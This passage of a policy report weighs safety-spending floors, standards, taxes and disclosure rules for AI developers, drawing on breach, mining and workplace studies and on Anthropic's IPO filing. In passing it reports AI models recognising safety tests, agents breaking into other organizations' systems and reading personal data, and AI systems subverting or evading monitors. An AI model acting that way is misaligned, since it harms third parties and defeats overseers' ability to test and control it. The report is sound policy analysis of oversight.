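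The developer does better by spending more of the safety compute early, because knowledge gained early reduces all later hazards and customers' compute becomes more valuable as models improve. If the developer does this and takes the compute from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. In both cases, the total hazard falls by about half. The best policy Gan tested that also slowed capability research did less than one percentage point better.

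The 75 percent starting point is a judgment from the AI Futures Project, and so is most of the effect of safety research. Gan set the productivity of that research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause lowered it only to 70 percent, safety research would be about a sixth as productive, and the policy would achieve much less. The 5 percent safety share and the 50 percent research share are also assumptions. Gan describes the results as a scenario built from such judgments, so they are not a forecast that more safety spending would prevent catastrophe in 24 cases out of 100.

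The advice to spend early is also less certain than it looks. It conflicts with ptd's plan, which raises the share only after a score of 205. Gan's main case assumes that safety knowledge never becomes outdated. If methods developed for today's models stop working on later ones, saving some of the effort until those models exist makes more sense.

Gan finds that committing to a constant share in advance sacrifices little. This is encouraging for a simple floor, but only if safety work doesn't also advance capabilities. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and enforce the chosen shares. The model therefore shows what reallocation might achieve if developers actually carried it out, and leaves out most of the ways they could avoid it.

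### Performance standards and taxes

Like nuclear regulation, a performance standard requires a result and lets the developer decide how to achieve it. Wasting compute or relabeling projects doesn't help a developer pass a test, and a developer that finds a cheaper way to make its models safe can keep the savings. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member quoted by The Next Web, argued similarly that a pause should give developers enough time to meet a safety bar, rather than last for a fixed period.

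OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested one kind of standard, described in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. A developer could get around a limit based on loss alone by improving its models in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which doesn't affect this measure. Pachocki's proposal would combine loss with other measurements, which should help prevent this.

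Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on risk itself the ideal rule. In their example, a developer must keep the risk of existential catastrophe it creates below 1 percent each month, as judged by independent assessors. That would still allow a risk of up to about 11 percent over a year. The rule would reward a developer for using a less efficient but safer design, which a spending floor would not. But nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a rule based on subjective judgments depends heavily on a competent and well-intentioned government.

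*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that is closer to a set of standards than to a spending minimum. It calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development. Its five principles don't include a required share of spending on safety.

The best argument for a spending floor is that a regulator can measure how many chips a developer devotes to safety research before it can measure how safe the developer's models are. A developer might pass every available test because its models recognize the tests, and requiring it to fund more research could help produce better tests. A developer may also neglect research even under a good safety standard, because the standard covers its own models and the benefits of a published discovery go largely to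 others. But standards would still be needed alongside a floor, because the safety team might find a serious problem and have no power to stop a release.

Standards also need audits of compute, because a developer could otherwise switch off a required safeguard on chips the auditor doesn't know about, as Lifland points out.

A tax would let developers decide how much to cut back but make them pay for the danger they impose on others. A 10 percent tax on $22 billion of yearly capability research would raise $2.2 billion, more than the estimated cost of Anthropic's safety compute. The government could spend the money on researchers outside the company, who would have less reason to disguise capability work as safety. If the tax covered all compute, the government would not have to define capability research, but customers and safety researchers would pay too. As Gan notes, Jones ends the paper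 on spending against existential risk by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

The right tax rate is hard to set because it depends on how much danger each unit of compute adds. In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, making compute more expensive can reduce safety. Gan also cites a 2023 paper by Guerreiro and colleagues, which found that taxes are inadequate when developers disagree about the risk. A developer that thinks a catastrophe is impossible may pay the tax and continue, while a more worried competitor slows down. If danger rises sharply beyond some level of capability, a firm limit is safer than a tax that a rich company can afford.

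Lifland and colleagues would generally begin with the rules that are easiest to enforce and move toward a limit on risk as assessors became more capable. A spending floor makes the most sense as an early rule, combined with publication of the safety work and a cap on capability research. A regulator would still need to watch for developers that focused on satisfying the rule, as hospitals may have done under security mandates.

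## Disclosure rules

A government could also let AI developers choose their own safety budgets and require them to publish the figures. It would not have to decide whether 20 or 25 percent is right. But publishing the figures prevents no harm by itself, so this approach depends on how people react to them.

If companies had to report incidents, customers might switch to a competitor and investors might sell their shares. Regulators would have a better idea of where to inspect, and other companies could look for the same weakness in their own systems. Managers might also spend more on prevention because they don't want to have to announce a failure.

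The effect also depends on what a company has to disclose. A report of harm comes after someone has suffered it, which would be too late for the worst AI risks. Near misses can give an earlier warning, but only if somebody notices them. A company can describe its safety practices before anything goes wrong, though readers can't easily tell whether staff follow them. Spending figures can appear every quarter, even when there have been no incidents, but they measure effort rather than safety.

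### Telling people about stolen data

Between 2003 and 2018, every US state adopted a law requiring organizations to tell people about breaches of their personal data, according to Kesari (2024). Supporters hoped these laws would reduce identity theft, partly by giving companies a reason to improve their security.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) tested this in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using identity theft reports from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws in different years, the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states with and without a law. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 percent. Their estimate in an earlier draft was 5.7 percent, with a margin of error from 1.7 to 9.8 percent.

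They describe this as a reduction in theft caused by breaches, but the reports they analyzed covered all identity theft. Breaches caused at most 35 percent of the cases with a known cause. If the laws affected only those cases, a 6.1 percent fall overall would mean a fall of at least 17 percent in breach-related theft. The true effect could be larger still, because national companies with customers in California had to follow that state's law from 2003, and any resulting security improvements would also have protected people in states without a law.

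It is less clear that companies' security spending was responsible, because the laws also let people protect themselves, for example by closing accounts, and the study can't separate the two effects. Many people did very little, though. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10 percent of 163,000 consumers used the free credit monitoring. This makes company spending a more likely explanation, but it is also a reason to wonder whether the effect was so large. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones.

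Kesari thinks legal scholars have paid too little attention to how much data breach notification laws vary. The laws differ in who can enforce them, and some require companies to notify regulators as well as customers, according to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*. Notifying only customers doesn't tell regulators which companies to inspect.

Customers seem to put little pressure on companies. In 2014, hackers stole 56 million card numbers from the retailer Home Depot. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores that were within three miles of a Lowe's, its main competitor, with 114 that were not. Angry customers could have switched most easily at the first group, but sales there showed no sign of falling relative to sales at the other stores in the weeks after the news.

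The sales estimate's margin of error is wide enough to allow for a fall of about 16 percent. The estimate for customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than 5 percent unlikely. Hydari and colleagues suggest that notification laws may therefore be ineffective. That goes too far, because a company that announces a breach may also face lawsuits and has to pay for notifying its customers. Home Depot also seems not to have known about the theft for months, until a journalist reported it, and no law can make a company announce a breach it hasn't noticed.

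### Mine safety records and press releases

Investors may react more strongly than customers. When US companies first had to report their toxic emissions, their share prices fell an average of 0.3 percent that day. The companies whose share prices fell the most later cut their emissions the most, according to research cited by Romanosky and colleagues.

Since 2010, mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have had to include their safety records in their financial reports. Anyone could already find these records elsewhere, so the rule mainly changed who was likely to read them. In a study published in 2017, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners were subject to the rule with mines whose owners were not. Injuries and citations for safety violations each fell by about 11 percent. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool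 for Social Change* gives 13 percent for injuries, from a version of the study that covered 151 owners.

Mines report their own injuries, so owners could have hidden some, but government inspectors issue the citations. Productivity also fell as labor costs rose, which suggests owners actually changed how their mines operated.

The main doubt concerns timing, because Congress passed the disclosure rule about three months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. The mine belonged to a listed company, so other listed owners may have expected closer attention after the disaster, whatever their financial reports contained. Woody also objects that the rule leaves out mining companies that aren't registered with the SEC. A similar rule for AI would miss any developer that had not sold shares to the public.

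Matthew Johnson's 2020 study of workplace safety found a much larger effect. In 2009, the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000 or $45,000. Johnson compared workplaces near employers fined just above the cutoff with workplaces near employers fined just below it, since the two groups should otherwise have been similar. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers. The agency would have needed about 210 more inspections to get the same improvement without publicity.

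The press releases worked on employers that had not yet been in the news, which is good evidence that managers will pay to avoid embarrassment. But an inspector had visited each workplace named in the releases, found specific violations and imposed a fine. AI developers mostly write their own safety reports, and no agency can yet inspect a model for dangerous behavior as reliably as it can check for a missing guardrail.

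### Why companies keep quiet

Companies can avoid this kind of publicity by not reporting their failures. In 2018, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyberattacks that companies disclosed with ones that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Company values fell by about 0.7 percent in the month of a disclosed attack, but by 3.6 percent when a withheld attack came to light. The researchers concluded that managers tend to withhold the more serious attacks. Investors may also have been punishing companies for the secrecy, which would explain some of the larger fall.

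The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents leaves less room for this. A listed company must report an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. At first, several companies reported more than the rule required, using the new form for incidents they did not consider material or had not finished assessing. In May 2024, an SEC official asked them to report those elsewhere. The extra reports don't show whether the companies spent more on security or had fewer breaches. The rule also concerns a company's own systems, so it might not apply to a listed developer whose AI agents broke into someone else's.

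Penalties for what a company reports can also discourage it from looking for problems. Suppose a search for dangerous flaws costs $1 million and has a 20 percent chance of finding one. Fixing the flaw would save the company $10 million, so the search is worth $2 million on average, more than it costs. But if the company must announce any flaw it finds, and this costs it $8 million in fines and lost sales, finding a flaw is worth only $2 million. The search is then worth $400,000 on average, less than it costs, so the company does better by not looking.

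In this example, the search remains worthwhile as long as an announcement costs less than $5 million. A regulator could reduce penalties for flaws that companies find themselves, or require the search. US aviation does something like the first. Pilots who accidentally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty if they report it within ten days to a confidential NASA system. For AI developers, a regulator might do both, since a company that has to run the tests anyway gains less by avoiding bad news.

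### What AI developers have to disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but it helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply with the Act.

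| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| Company revenue for the strictest duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
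| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Published safety spending | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Disclosure rules mainly cover developers' practices rather than their budgets. Large developers in California must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The European code comes closest to regulating budgets. Developers who sign it promise to give the people managing severe risks enough money, staff and computing power, but they don't have to publish the amounts.

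The fines differ greatly in size. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. At that rate, 3 percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. A small fine can still matter if the violation becomes public, as the press releases about workplace safety suggest.

The compute thresholds may matter more. Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. California requires a public report only for models above that threshold, so as training methods improve, a developer may be able to release a very capable model without publishing a report. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposed a threshold of 10^25.

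California's incident reporting rules do little to help other developers learn from incidents. They mostly cover events that injure people, though they also cover a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt. The reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027. A competitor with the same weakness could wait more than a year for a summary that might not describe the problem in enough detail to fix it.

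Anthropic says transparency alone is no longer enough and proposes adding regular reports on a developer's overall risk, reviews by independent evaluators and government power to block dangerous releases. The disclosures in its summary do not include a safety budget. But the rules would apply to some developers because they spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, so a regulator would need at least part of their spending data.

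### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's October filing for a stock market listing contains far more about risk than most companies publish. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*) and run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

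Some of this information is useful to people who will never buy the shares. Mills reports that, according to the filing, four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. In one incident, a model found a password, gained administrator control and read someone's personal information. Anthropic also admitted that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

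Securities law requires companies to describe the risks their investors face, so harm to anyone else counts only if it also hurts the company. Suppose an accident did $2 billion of damage to other people but cost Anthropic only $100 million in fines and settlements. That is about 0.6 percent of its revenue for one quarter, so investors might reasonably care little about it. Stricter liability would make more public harms matter to investors, up to the amount the company could pay. US accounting rules require a listed company to report its total spending on research and development, but not how much of that goes to safety.

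Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" on harms to people other than investors. It would explain, for example, who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which means it must already balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware law requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served those people, but Chakravorti says Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts and not the results.

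Chakravorti would base the statement partly on a register of 103 AI risks compiled from investigations, court cases and other reports. One entry involves a person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. Such a register is good for finding harms that companies have ignored, but it would provide little information about a catastrophe without precedent.

Anthropic also warned investors that opponents could use its public statements about AI risks against it in court. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably conclude that saying less is safer. This is a problem for any disclosure rule that doesn't specify in detail what companies must report, because the most candid company then gives its opponents the most material.

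### Regular figures on AI research and oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that would show how much AI research is done by AI systems and whether people can still oversee it. The metrics include how a company divides its compute, how its researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems try to subvert the company's controls. A company could also recheck past work to see how many errors its reviewers missed.

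No single metric is enough, but some are informative together. If a company lets AI make more of its important decisions while the number of defects in AI-produced research rises, it probably needs more oversight. The easiest metrics to collect are mostly inputs, such as the number of researchers or the division of compute. Reviewing missed errors comes much closer to measuring protection, but Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort.

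One proposal is for companies to report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, and governments might then publish industry totals. With so few developers, these totals may not keep each company's figure confidential. If the total covers only two companies, each can work out the other's figure by subtracting its own. With more companies, an average safety share of 10 percent could mean that three similar developers each spend 10 percent, or that they spend 2, 3 and 25 percent. Customers and investors would not know which, though regulators would.

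Voluntary disclosure can spread. In November 2026, OpenAI published a chart of how its models' pretraining loss had changed over time, and Kaplan responded in December with the same chart for Anthropic. Such data are rarely public, and each company can now compare its progress with the other's. Anthropic's estimate of its safety compute does not seem to have prompted a similar exchange.

Outside reviewers can supply information that a company wouldn't publish itself, though they still depend on its cooperation. After Anthropic invited METR's researchers in, METR concluded from interviews and about 11 weeks of internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*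 (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A legal right of access would make it harder for a company to admit evaluators only in good years.

### What a safety budget disclosure should contain

A single percentage is too easy to misread or manipulate. The table gives an example of a more useful disclosure, for an imaginary developer.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| All research compute | $10 billion | $20 billion |
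| Compute for research that serves only safety | $600 million | $1 billion |
| Compute for research that serves both safety and capability | $1 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Safety research staff | 200 | 210 |
| Compute requests from safety staff that managers refused | 10% | 35% |
| Planted dangerous actions that monitors caught | 80% | 70% |

This developer could truthfully announce that it had more than doubled its safety compute, from $1.6 billion to $3.4 billion, and raised safety's share of research compute from 16 to 17 percent. But the share for research that serves only safety fell from 6 to 5 percent, the staff barely grew, and managers refused far more of their requests. If OpenAI had published data on refused requests, leaders of its Superalignment team could more easily have shown that they weren't getting the compute they were promised.

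The monitoring result matters most because it gives evidence about protection. If staff planted 500 dangerous actions each year, a fall in the share caught from 80 to 70 percent would be too large to attribute to chance. But the newer tests might have been harder, so the developer would need to repeat some of the old ones.

The developer should also publish its planned safety budget at the start of the year and explain any shortfall at the end. The figures should cover the whole year and keep the same definitions, and an outside auditor should check how the developer classified its projects. Monitoring should be listed separately, since the developer could otherwise cut research on future models and keep the total unchanged by spending more on monitoring.

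Those figures would still leave out what extra money could achieve. So the developer should also describe the most valuable safety projects it decided not to fund, with the cost and expected benefit of each. For example, managers might have declined to spend $50 million to extend monitoring from 60 to 90 percent of the company's AI agents. Outsiders could then debate that decision knowing what the money would have bought, though they would still have to judge how likely those agents were to cause serious harm.

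Publishing budgets could also lower them. Many security chiefs follow industry practice, and after India's legal minimum for corporate spending on social projects took effect, large companies that had been spending more cut back. A developer that spends 15 percent of its research compute on safety might do the same if it learned that its competitors spend 5 percent. The studies of breaches, mines and workplaces did not test this, because those companies disclosed failures, not budgets. Publishing the monitoring results alongside the spending would make such a cut harder to defend if protection got worse.

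Some details should go only to auditors and regulators. A list of attacks that a developer's monitors usually miss would help anyone planning an attack, and it might end up in the next model's training data. The public could still see the overall detection rate and whether it had improved.
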